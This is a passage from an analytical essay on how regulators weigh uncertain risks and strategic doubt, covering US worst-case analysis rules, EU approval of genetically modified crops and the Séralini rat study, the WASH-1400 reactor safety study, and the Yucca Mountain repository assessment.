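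Under the new text, an agency still had to disclose missing information and obtain it if the cost was not exorbitant. Otherwise, the agency had to state in the impact statement what was missing and why it mattered, summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. These effects included low-probability catastrophes, if the analysis was "supported by credible scientific evidence", was not "based on pure conjecture", and stayed within the "rule of reason". Courts already used that rule to excuse agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative consequences.

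The Council declined to define credible evidence closely and quoted a dictionary definition of "credible", "capable of being believed". It said that agencies must include responsible opposing views as well as the majority opinion. Agencies would then decide which view deserved acceptance. They no longer had to state how probable the catastrophe was, though the Council encouraged them to do so when the figures were fairly reliable.

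Business groups mostly supported the change and environmental groups mostly opposed it. Nicholas Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, had already defended the old regulation as meant for "rare but important circumstances". Some critics asked whether worst-case analyses were really hard to write, or whether agencies did not want to admit the harm their favoured programmes might do. The Council answered that such analyses were possible but flawed, and that the new text contained no loophole for reluctant agencies. Valerie Fogleman, in *Worst Case Analyses*, thought it did, because an agency that did not find the evidence of a danger credible could comply merely by disclosing what information was missing and explaining its relevance. Her objection is strong, because the agency judging the evidence is often the one that wants to proceed.

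Fogleman also argued that the older rulings might still oblige agencies to analyse the worst case, regardless of what the Council did. The Ninth Circuit agreed in a dispute over a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley, where the Forest Service lacked information about the effect on mule deer. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Petitioners* (1988) argued that the act itself imposed no such duty. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted that argument in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It also found that the Council had good reason to replace a requirement that could distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

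### Exaggerated doubt or avoided questions

The best evidence of strategic behaviour in these cases concerns the agencies. To show the benefits of a deeper channel at Galveston, the Corps forecast how much grain and other bulk cargo would pass through. But it said the number of ships carrying that cargo was unknown when it had to estimate whether they might collide with oil tankers. Gee pointed out that the Corps could have calculated the number from its own figures with simple arithmetic. This shift in the standard of proof justifies suspicion, although no internal document shows that anyone at the Corps planned it. The Forest Service's refusal to investigate the reported illnesses is also hard to explain by a lack of resources, since it could at least have waited for another agency's findings.

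The evidence against the challengers is weaker. Their doubt about 2,4-D matched what the Bureau's own expert had said, and in the Supreme Court they conceded that the regulation did not cover frivolous possibilities. The Bureau had reviewed the few studies suggesting harm and found them scientifically unconvincing. It may have been right, but disagreeing about weak studies does not prove bad faith on either side. Doubt remained after three more decades of research. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified 2,4-D as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence from animals and inadequate evidence from people.

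The Council had reason to worry that challengers would demand ever-worse scenarios. After the Ninth Circuit's rulings, an opponent could demand an analysis without showing that harm was at all likely, and could hope for an injunction while the agency wrote it. But the Council's notices cite no case in which challengers kept adding variables to a scenario. When critics said that no appeals court had required a worst-case analysis without some scientific evidence or opinion to support it, the Council named no counterexample and replied that the requirement was flawed anyway.

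### The law since 2025

The 1986 wording on credible evidence and conjecture remained through several revisions of the Council's regulations, but it no longer binds federal agencies as a common rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had required the Council to issue binding regulations. The Council removed all its regulations, effective April 2025, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The act, as Congress amended it in 2023, requires agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects and does not mention a worst case.

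The Supreme Court has also made delay harder to obtain. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the impact statement did not adequately analyse the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. The majority told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail a statement needs and how far it should follow indirect effects. It added that courts need not overturn a project's approval because of a defective statement unless there is reason to think that the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

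## European approval of genetically modified crops

The European Union puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop, one whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Under a 2003 regulation, the EU may authorise a GM food only if the applicant has "adequately and sufficiently demonstrated" that it has no adverse effects on human health, animal health or the environment. The regulation requires applicants to bound the risk but sets no numerical tolerance limit, so experts and then politicians have to judge how much evidence is enough.

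The applicant, normally the company that developed the crop, pays for the safety studies and submits them to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) describes the core of the assessment as a comparison between the GM crop and a nearly identical conventional one. EFSA looks at the inserted DNA, how the plants grow and what they contain. Since 2013 the applicant has also had to feed the whole crop to rats for 90 days. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, but it pauses that period whenever it asks for more data.

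The European Commission then drafts a decision and the member states vote on it. They need a qualified majority, currently 55% of the countries representing 65% of the population, to approve or reject the draft. They have almost never reached one on GM crops, so the decision returns to the Commission. The Commission has usually authorised imports, but it has been much more reluctant to let farmers grow the crops.

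An application to grow a genetically modified crop can go undecided for more than a decade. Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow 1507, an insect-resistant maize it had developed, and EFSA issued its first favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When governments discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Under the weighted voting of the time, 19 were too few to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize itself, but left the application undecided. Delay helped the maize's opponents because the crop was not yet on the market, much as it had helped the tobacco companies, whose product was already on sale.

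After a crop was approved, a country could still ban it on its own territory under a safeguard clause if new information suggested a danger. Six countries did so between 1997 and 2000. The EU's scientific committees reviewed their reasons and found nothing that changed the original assessments. The Commission proposed lifting eight of the bans in 2005, but the member states voted to keep them.

### The Séralini study

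The best-known doubt about a GM crop came from Gilles-Eric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen. In September 2012 his team published a two-year study of NK603, a maize that Monsanto had engineered to survive the company's weedkiller Roundup. Monsanto had fed the maize to rats for only 90 days.

*Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014), the later version of the paper, describes 200 rats divided by sex into groups of ten. One group of each sex ate conventional maize and drank plain water. Six groups of each sex ate GM maize, grown with or without Roundup, as 11%, 22% or 33% of their diet. The other three groups of each sex ate conventional maize and drank water containing Roundup. The team reported that treated females died at two to three times the rate of the controls and developed large mammary tumours earlier and more often, and that treated males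 had 2.5 to 5.5 times as many liver abnormalities.

All these comparisons depend on ten control rats of each sex. Two of the ten control females died before the average lifespan, compared with seven of the ten in the worst-affected groups. If diet made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear in about 3.5% of such comparisons. The team compared nine treated groups of females, so finding one gap of this size is less surprising than it would be in a single comparison. It also used the same ten controls for all nine groups, so if those rats happened to live unusually long, every treated group would look worse.

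The rats were Sprague-Dawleys, a strain that often develops mammary tumours without treatment. Five of the ten control females had them by the end. The results bore little relation to dose. Three of the ten males that drank the most Roundup had marked or severe kidney disease, as did three control males and six of the males that drank the least. Séralini and colleagues suggest that the maize and the herbicide disturb hormones, whose effects need not rise with dose. That is possible, but chance would produce a similar pattern.

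*A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012) reported that EFSA found the study's design and statistics too poor for use in a safety assessment. France's biotechnology council, the HCB, concluded that the study could not establish a causal link between the maize and the rats' illnesses. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. According to the team's own account, *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, the editor found no fraud and gave inconclusive data as the reason. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the study in June 2014, with a note that this implied no judgment of its content. Kenya's government cited the study when it banned imports of GM food in November 2012, and did not lift the ban until October 2022, nearly nine years after the retraction.

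### The cost of an answer

Three larger, publicly funded projects also fed GM maize to rats. GRACE and G-TwYST were European, and GMO90+ was French. Two of them tested MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide. It is the only GM crop that farmers grow commercially in the EU. The budgets below come from Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of GM crops, and from its writer Meunier (2014), in *OGM : cinq projets européens pour éviter à terme les analyses de toxicologie ?*.

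| Study | Maize | Longest trial | Rats per sex on each diet | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Séralini | NK603 | 2 years | 10 | €3.2 million |
| GRACE | MON810 | 1 year | 16 in its first 90-day trials | €7.8 million |
| G-TwYST | NK603 | 2 years | 50 in the cancer trial | €3.8 million |
| GMO90+ | MON810 and NK603 | 6 months | 30 | €2.5 million |

None of the projects found harm from the maize. GRACE's *Final Report Summary* describes four 90-day trials and a one-year trial. In the first two, several blood measurements and organ weights differed significantly between rats fed GM maize and controls, but these differences did not recur in the other trials. GMO90+ looked for early biological signs of harm in blood, urine and organs. INRAE's *MON 810 and NK603 GM Maize* (2018) reported that the project found none related to the GM diets.

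G-TwYST came closest to repeating Séralini's experiment. Steinberg and colleagues used 1,160 rats in two 90-day trials and one two-year trial, and chose a strain less prone to tumours. They found no adverse effects from the maize, but one result could easily have started another controversy. More males died early on the diet with the most Roundup-treated maize (27 of 50) than on the control diet (18 of 50). The researchers pointed out that the males on the maize diet had grown heavier, which is known to shorten rats' lives, and that pituitary tumours, the main cause of death, were no more common among them overall. Females on the same diet died less often than their controls. The researchers' explanation is plausible, though they offered it after seeing the result.

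Some unexplained differences are unavoidable in a large study. G-TwYST ran 3,472 tests for differences between groups, and about 5% of such tests, or some 170, should come out significant by chance. A determined opponent could pick the most frightening of these false positives. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale in the 90-day trials that the EU requires for each new GM crop. GRACE and G-TwYST both recommended feeding trials only when earlier tests point to a specific concern.

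*OGM : les analyses de toxicologie bientôt déclarées inutiles ?* (Meunier, 2019) puts the total cost of the follow-up research at €15 million, five times that of the Séralini study. This overstates the cost of responding to Séralini because it includes GRACE, which began three months before his paper appeared, tested a different maize and also funded large literature reviews. G-TwYST alone cost only slightly more than the original study. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists just under €3 million in EU contributions to G-TwYST.

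The larger difference was in time. Séralini's photographs of rats with enormous tumours reached the public at once, while the full G-TwYST results appeared in February 2019, more than six years later. Other doubts took far less work to raise than those from the rat study. Séralini's group had earlier re-analysed Monsanto's feeding data for three GM maizes, without a new animal experiment, and reported signs of toxicity. EFSA still had to respond, and according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, it reviewed the analyses and rejected their conclusions.

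Even an expensive feeding trial leaves a wide upper bound on risk. Steinberg and colleagues calculated that a trial with 50 rats of each sex per group could reliably detect an increase in a disease that normally affects 1% of rats only if the disease became 16 times as common. With 100 rats instead of 50, it would still have to become nine times as common. They concluded that adding animals helps little. A strict rule that required feeding trials alone to bound the risk could therefore keep out almost any crop, including conventional ones.

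Critics also dispute what G-TwYST tested. Meunier points out that the control feed contained traces of GM maize and of glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. If minute doses cause the full effect, as Séralini theorizes, the controls would have been affected too, and the trial could not have detected the difference. But such traces are common in ordinary feed, which would make the theory very hard to test. *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603 does not provide evidence* (2018), from Testbiotech, a German group critical of GM crops, accepted that the trial showed no clear signs of health effects. It denied that one such study could establish the safety of GM food in general.

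### Which doubts judges accept

In a case about an antibiotic, European judges set a minimum standard for the doubts that can justify a ban. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, which farmers added to animal feed to speed growth, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Its manufacturer, Pfizer Animal Health, sued. The court upheld the ban in 2002, although an EU scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk and nobody had conclusively proved that resistance spread in this way. It ruled that governments may act before a risk is proven, and may depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. They may not demand proof of zero risk, or act on a purely hypothetical risk or "mere conjecture", wording close to the American regulation of 1986.

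The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about European delays in approving GM crops. WTO rules allow a country to restrict a product provisionally when the scientific evidence is "insufficient". In 2006 a panel ruled that evidence is insufficient only if it does not permit an adequate risk assessment. The EU's own committees had assessed the crops that six member states banned, so the panel rejected the bans. It also found that the EU had caused undue delay by approving no GM crops between 1999 and 2003. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. Under its test, evidence can count as sufficient even when scientists cannot put a tight upper bound on the risk.

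A third ruling concerned Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer who planted MON810 although Italy had banned it in 2013. Italy cited new studies by two national institutes, but EFSA found nothing in them to change its earlier conclusions. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a country may take emergency measures against an approved GM crop only if it is evident that the crop is likely to pose a serious risk. The court held that the precautionary principle could not loosen that condition, because the crop had already passed a full assessment. Approval therefore shifts the burden of proof from the company, which had to demonstrate safety, to any government that wants an emergency ban, which must show that a serious risk is likely.

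These rulings had less effect on the votes before approval, in which a government can oppose a crop without giving a scientific reason. Since 2015 governments have also been able to ban cultivation of approved crops for reasons such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, opted out within months. Many governments clearly had objections other than health, though their health concerns may also have been sincere.

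### Who controls the evidence

The critics have good reason to distrust a system in which companies test their own products. Monsanto kept the full rat study of another maize, MON863, confidential until a German court ordered its release in 2005. The companies may also test crops that were grown differently from those farmers sell. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* cites a review of research on soybeans engineered to survive the herbicide glyphosate. The review found that many of the crops in feeding studies had never been sprayed with glyphosate, and that industry had carried out or paid for most of the studies.

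Independent scientists could not easily fill the gap, because buyers of GM seed in the United States had to sign licences that restricted research. Scientists often needed the company's permission to study a crop, and sometimes to publish the results. In February 2009, 26 specialists in maize insects, mostly at public universities, complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that these licences made independent research on many important questions legally impossible. They withheld their names because they depended on the companies' cooperation. They also said they did not oppose the technology, so their complaint is hard to dismiss as a tactic. Later that year the seed industry agreed to principles giving public researchers more freedom, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that research opened up somewhat after the letter. The agency also reports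 that the US Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology research between 1992 and 2002, only 1% of it on risks.

Under such restrictions, a lack of published evidence of harm is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if research were unrestricted. This does not mean that the companies were hiding harm, and the publicly funded trials found none in the two types of maize they tested. Critics distrust those trials too. Testbiotech found that five of the six coordinators of EU research projects on GM plants had strong ties to institutions affiliated with the industry. However, GRACE published its data, so outsiders could check its conclusions.

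### Evidence of strategy on both sides

No internal document suggests that Séralini's team disbelieved its own warning, but the way it presented the study deserves suspicion. Nicole reports that journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to agree not to contact anyone else about it before publication. The team said it wanted to prevent leaks, but the agreement also kept independent experts out of the first news reports. The paper included photographs of treated rats with tumours but none of a control rat, although half the control females had mammary tumours.

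The republished paper also shifts its standard of proof. It reports that the treated females had about three times as many tumours as Sprague-Dawley females in the largest earlier study. In the next sentence it rejects comparisons with earlier studies as irrelevant, partly because the rats in those studies may have eaten contaminated feed. Elsewhere it calls for larger studies to "confirm or refute" the trend in tumours and deaths, yet concludes that the results "clearly indicate" severe harm. The team may well have believed in the danger while overstating the evidence for it.

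Séralini's supporters accuse his critics of a double standard, because Monsanto's study took blood measurements from the same number of rats per group. The charge is fair for those measurements, since a study too small to establish harm is also too small to establish safety. It is weaker for tumours and deaths, which are so common in old rats that researchers need larger groups to distinguish an effect from chance. Monsanto had also dismissed statistically significant differences in its own study as biologically meaningless, which its critics saw as an excuse for ignoring unfavourable results. GRACE's results suggest that many such differences are random.

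Monsanto's conduct after the study appeared is better documented. Company files released in American lawsuits in 2017 show that one of its toxicologists claimed to have used his relationship with the journal's editor during the controversy, and that the company encouraged outside experts to write critical letters. The editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto shortly before the study came out. He said that he was not under contract when he retracted the paper and that the company played no part in the decision. The files show a deliberate campaign against the study, but the study's statistics were still flawed, and EFSA and the HCB had already criticised them independently.

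Governments exaggerated doubt too. In January 2008 the chairman of a French advisory committee announced "serious doubts" about MON810 maize, and most of the committee's scientists protested that they had not used those words. France banned it anyway. The country's highest administrative court overturned the ban in 2011 and a second one in 2013, and the government issued a new ban each time.

### The rules on gene editing

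In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws also cover gene-edited plants, in which breeders change DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on lighter rules in December 2025, and Parliament adopted them on June 17, 2026. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that the rules create two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once regulators verify this, they treat the plant like a conventional one. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and authorisation. According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, member states may also ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

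A category 1 developer therefore has to prove a claim about the plant's DNA that a laboratory can check, not that the plant is harmless. This leaves opponents less room to exaggerate doubt and developers less reason to understate it. But similarity to conventional breeding does not by itself limit risk. Conventional breeders produced the Lenape potato, which American growers stopped growing around 1970 because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Robinson and Antoniou (2026) object in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* that the criteria for category 1 are inadequate by themselves.

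The new rules will apply from 2028. They will not end the dispute over crops like NK603 and MON810, because Parliament insisted that category 1 exclude plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides.

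## Reactor accident estimates and the Yucca Mountain repository

European regulators never had to state the risk from a GM crop as a number, but American nuclear officials put numbers on dangers that nobody had observed. In 1975 they published an estimate of the chance that the core of a commercial power reactor would melt. In 2008 they projected how much radiation might leak from a waste repository under Yucca Mountain, Nevada, over the next million years.

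### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of reactor accidents under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hendrie (1979), chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Congress that the AEC had wanted a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. The AEC therefore had reason to hope for a low estimate. Stephen Hanauer, one of its senior advisers, supported the study but, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

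Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count when it prepared the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. The study reported that American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, that record could show only that each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown was below about 1 in 67.

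To get a lower figure, the team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. Some branches end in a safe shutdown and others in a melted core. The team estimated the chance that each safety system fails with a fault tree, which traces the failure back to causes such as broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors. If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the two together would melt a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. But multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire or an earthquake could break the pipe and disable the cooling at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

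The team added up the branches and put the chance of a melted core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. Most such accidents would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. The summary put the yearly chance of dying at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and, for someone living near a reactor, 1 in 5 billion from a reactor accident. It put the chance of an accident at the 100 reactors killing 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteor.

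These comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere the summary described an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor-year that would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total of thousands of cases. For 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure in the comparison with meteors. A careful reader could work this out, but few people who saw the comparison would have.

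The team stated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of 5, which would put the chance of a core meltdown between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its error ranges were in general "greatly understated".

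The reviewers found mistakes in both directions. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make the risk look too low. It had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this omission would make the risk look too high. One statistical adjustment that the reviewers called "plain wrong" slightly raised the estimate. They remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate instead.

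The reviewers' clearest example of false precision concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when inserted. The team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods in one type of reactor would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in every 100 affects all three rods, they fail together once in a million attempts. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two probabilities is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the team's figure.

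The effect on the study's conclusions was smaller than a factor of 500. NRC staff later used a fault that engineers had found during a test in Germany to estimate the chance that a reactor's whole shutdown system would fail, and their estimate was four to five times higher than the study's. The reviewers objected mainly to the false confidence. They wrote that when data are too scarce for a single number, analysts should give bounds and carry them through the rest of the calculation.

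The team had also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of those 98 lacked an automatic pump shut-off, a feature that made one route to a core meltdown ten times less likely.

A range that is too narrow can also make the average risk look too low. The study usually reported medians, and some readers mistook them for averages. It assumed lopsided distributions, in which the average exceeds the median by more as the range widens. If the true risk has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 5 of the median, the average is about 1.6 times the median, and with a factor of 30 it is about 8.5 times the median. The reviewers were sure that a factor of 5 was too small, but said they did not have time to calculate a better number.

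Industry analysts accepted part of the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high but that its error ranges were 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981) cites another industry view, that the study had perhaps understated the ranges but not necessarily "greatly". Critics and industry analysts more or less agreed that the study's risk estimates were less certain than it had reported.

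Lewis and colleagues called the analysis "a conscientious and honest effort", so the calculations were falsely precise but showed no sign of deceit. The summary is more suspicious. According to Hendrie, Lewis told the NRC that the summary was a public statement about reactor safety and that its writers should not have presented it as part of the study. The reviewers also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good objections from outsiders.

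The reviewers also criticised opponents of nuclear power. Some comments on the study contained no evidence of an error, no better analysis and no sign of technical expertise, which made the useful comments hard to find. Part of the NRC staff had responded with what the reviewers called a "siege mentality", and kept defending the control rod calculation long after it had become indefensible. Staff who expect bad-faith criticism may stop listening to good-faith criticism too, and leave falsely precise estimates uncorrected.

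### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

The NRC called the Reactor Safety Study "a soundly based and impressive work" when it published the study in 1975. On January 18, 1979, it withdrew any past endorsement of the study's summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to distribute the study without a copy of the Lewis review. But it supported wider use of the study's method, especially for comparing designs and finding the most important weaknesses, since neither task requires an accurate estimate of overall risk.

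Ten weeks later, on March 28, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped, and a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Little radioactivity reached the public.

The study had identified this kind of accident. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances such as a stopped pump contributed much of the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. The team had also found that a weak valve arrangement was the largest source of risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had already dealt with it by the time of the review.

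The accident is weaker evidence about the overall figure. American power plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. If each reactor's yearly risk of a melted core was 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2.5%. With the risk at the upper end of the study's range, the chance was about 12%. A single accident cannot refute the estimate, but it is easier to reconcile with the wider range that the reviewers wanted.

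### A dose limit for a million years

Approval of the Yucca Mountain repository depended on a calculation, whereas WASH-1400 was not a licensing test and no reactor would have closed if its figure had been higher. In 1987 Congress chose the mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only candidate for a permanent repository for spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste. Before building it, the Department of Energy had to satisfy the NRC that radiation doses from future leaks would stay below a limit. This was close to a bounding rule, but the department had to compare the limit with the average projected dose instead of an upper bound.

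The Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) limited the dose from the repository to 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources, for the first 10,000 years. The limit applied to an imaginary person who lives about 11 miles from the repository, drinks two litres of local well water a day and eats some locally grown food.

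Nevada and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the EPA's 10,000-year compliance period was too short. Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had found in 1995 that the highest doses might come after tens or hundreds of thousands of years. They saw no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years and thought analysts could assess most of the relevant geology for about a million years. In July 2004 a federal appeals court agreed that the EPA had departed from this advice and struck down the 10,000-year period.

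The ruling suited Nevada, since opponents of a repository gain from a longer and less predictable period. It also had a sound scientific basis, because if the worst leaks come after 200,000 years, a limit that expires after 10,000 years does not protect the people most at risk.

In 2005 the EPA proposed keeping the original limit for the first 10,000 years and adding a limit of 350 millirem for the rest of the million years. The later limit would have applied to the median projection, which a few very bad outcomes hardly affect. After public comments, the EPA lowered the later limit to 100 millirem in 2008 and applied it to the average, which gives those outcomes more weight.

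### How the department calculated the dose

The department's performance assessment was a chain of computer models. Its analysts first estimated how much rain would soak into the mountain, including in wetter future climates. They then modelled how much of this water would reach the tunnels and how quickly it would corrode the metal waste containers. They also modelled how escaping radioactive material would move through the rock to the imaginary person's well, and calculated the resulting dose.

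Nobody knew the right values for several hundred of the inputs, such as corrosion rates, so the analysts gave each a range. The computer picked a value from every range, ran the whole chain and recorded the dose over time, repeating this for 300 sets of values. The analysts averaged the doses for each future year and compared the highest average with the limit.

The department's 2008 application estimated this peak at about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years, against a limit of 15, and about 2 millirem a year for the rest of the million years, against a limit of 100. Both estimates are well below the limits, but they depend on the models as well as the inputs. Running the same models 300 times gives no estimate of the chance that the argument behind those results is wrong.

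The rules let the Department of Energy leave out any event with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million. Its experts put the yearly chance of molten rock reaching the repository at about 1.7 in 100 million, so the event stayed in the assessment and accounted for much of the projected later dose. If they had estimated a chance half as large, the department could have omitted it. A cut-off like this is necessary, but it gives a developer a strong reason to care about small changes in the estimate of a probability that nobody can measure accurately.

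### The "reasonable expectation" standard

Regulators knew that nobody could prove what would happen in a million years, so they required the department to show a "reasonable expectation" of meeting the limits. Under NRC's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation*, this standard requires less than absolute proof, which is "impossible to attain" for disposal because long-term performance is so uncertain. The NRC must also allow for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections.

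The remaining provisions forbid analysts from leaving out an important factor simply because it is hard to quantify precisely, which prevents a developer from narrowing the estimated range by ignoring the least understood dangers. Analysts must also use the full range of defensible and reasonable values, not only extreme ones, so an opponent cannot defeat the project just by combining the worst imaginable value for each input.

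The standard still leaves the NRC to decide what is "defensible" and "reasonable". It works much like the 1986 American regulation on credible evidence, except that a separate agency judged the evidence of the department that wanted to build, after a hearing in which opponents could cross-examine the department's experts.

### The emails about fabricated records

The performance assessment depended on trustworthy records of who had run which models, with what software and data. In March 2005 the department announced it had found emails suggesting that US Geological Survey scientists had falsified some of these records. The scientists were modelling how much rain soaks into the mountain, and had written most of the emails between 1998 and 2000. One admitted inventing dates and names for the installation of computer programs, and added that if inspectors wanted more proof, "I will be happy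 to make up more stuff". In another message, a scientist described keeping one set of files for the quality inspectors and another that was actually used.

The inspectors general of the Energy and Interior departments investigated, and in 2006 federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The Energy Department's technical review compared the rainfall results with independent estimates and concluded that they were sound. The department still had Sandia National Laboratories redo the work, because it could not use results with unreliable records in a licence application. In the new model, more water entered the mountain than in the old one.

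The emails are good evidence of fabricated paperwork and contempt for the inspectors, but much weaker evidence that anyone falsified the science to make the mountain look safer. Although the department had an obvious interest in clearing the results, it produced a replacement estimate that was less favourable to itself, which it would probably not have done if it were trying to hide a danger.

The department's change to its test for the site deserves more suspicion. Its 1984 guidelines disqualified any site where groundwater could carry waste to the surroundings in less than 1,000 years. In 1996 scientists reported traces of fallout from nuclear weapons tests at the depth of the planned repository, which implied that some water had reached that depth within about 50 years. Later studies did not consistently reproduce the finding. In 2001 the department replaced the guidelines with a test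 based on the performance of the whole repository, including its metal containers.

Nevada accused the department of changing the rules because the mountain was going to fail the old ones. The department had a reasonable reply. The Academy's 1995 report had also favoured judging the repository as a whole system, and water moving fast through a few cracks would not necessarily carry much waste. But the change came after unfavourable data and helped the department.

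### Nevada's objections

Nevada opposed the repository regardless of what the assessment found. In 1989 its legislature made it illegal to store highly radioactive waste in the state, and in 2000 its chief water official refused the Department of Energy a permanent water supply. When President George W. Bush approved the site in 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed it, but Congress overrode the veto. The state also challenged the project in court at almost every stage.

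In December 2008 Nevada filed 229 formal objections to the licence application. The NRC's rules require each objection to identify a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion. In May 2009 the licensing judges admitted nearly 300 of the roughly 320 objections filed by all the parties, including more than 200 of Nevada's, which meant only that those objections deserved a hearing.

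Some of the objections were serious. The performance assessment relied on titanium shields to keep water and falling rock off the containers. The department planned to install them about a century after it began filling the tunnels, and Nevada doubted that a future government would pay for them or be able to install them. The department replied that it had committed to installing them. The projected doses depended on that promise, which nobody could test in 2009.

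Nevada probably also filed so many objections to delay the decision. Congress had given the NRC three years to decide, with a possible fourth, and hearings on hundreds of disputes could easily have used up that time. Nevada would benefit from the delay even if it lost on most points. This strategy does not show that Nevada manufactured the individual doubts. The rules screened out unsupported objections, and nearly all of Nevada's passed.

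### The staff findings and the end of the project

The hearings never took place. President Obama had campaigned against the repository, and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, was from Nevada. In March 2010 the department asked to withdraw its application. It told the judges that Yucca Mountain was "not a workable option" and that it was not claiming the site was unsafe or the application flawed. The judges refused to let it withdraw, but Congress stopped providing money and the NRC suspended the case in 2011.

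In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work with the roughly $11 million it had left. In October 2014 its staff concluded that the department's application met the safety requirements for the period after closure, including the dose limits. The staff completed their review in January 2015 and recommended against authorising construction because the department did not control all the necessary land and water rights and an environmental study was unfinished. They finished that study in 2016 and found that effects on groundwater would be small.

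The findings favour the department, but they do not amount to a licence. No judge has heard the hundreds of admitted objections, and the commissioners have never ruled on safety. The project stopped because a state with powerful allies opposed it, not because of exaggerated doubt or false precision.

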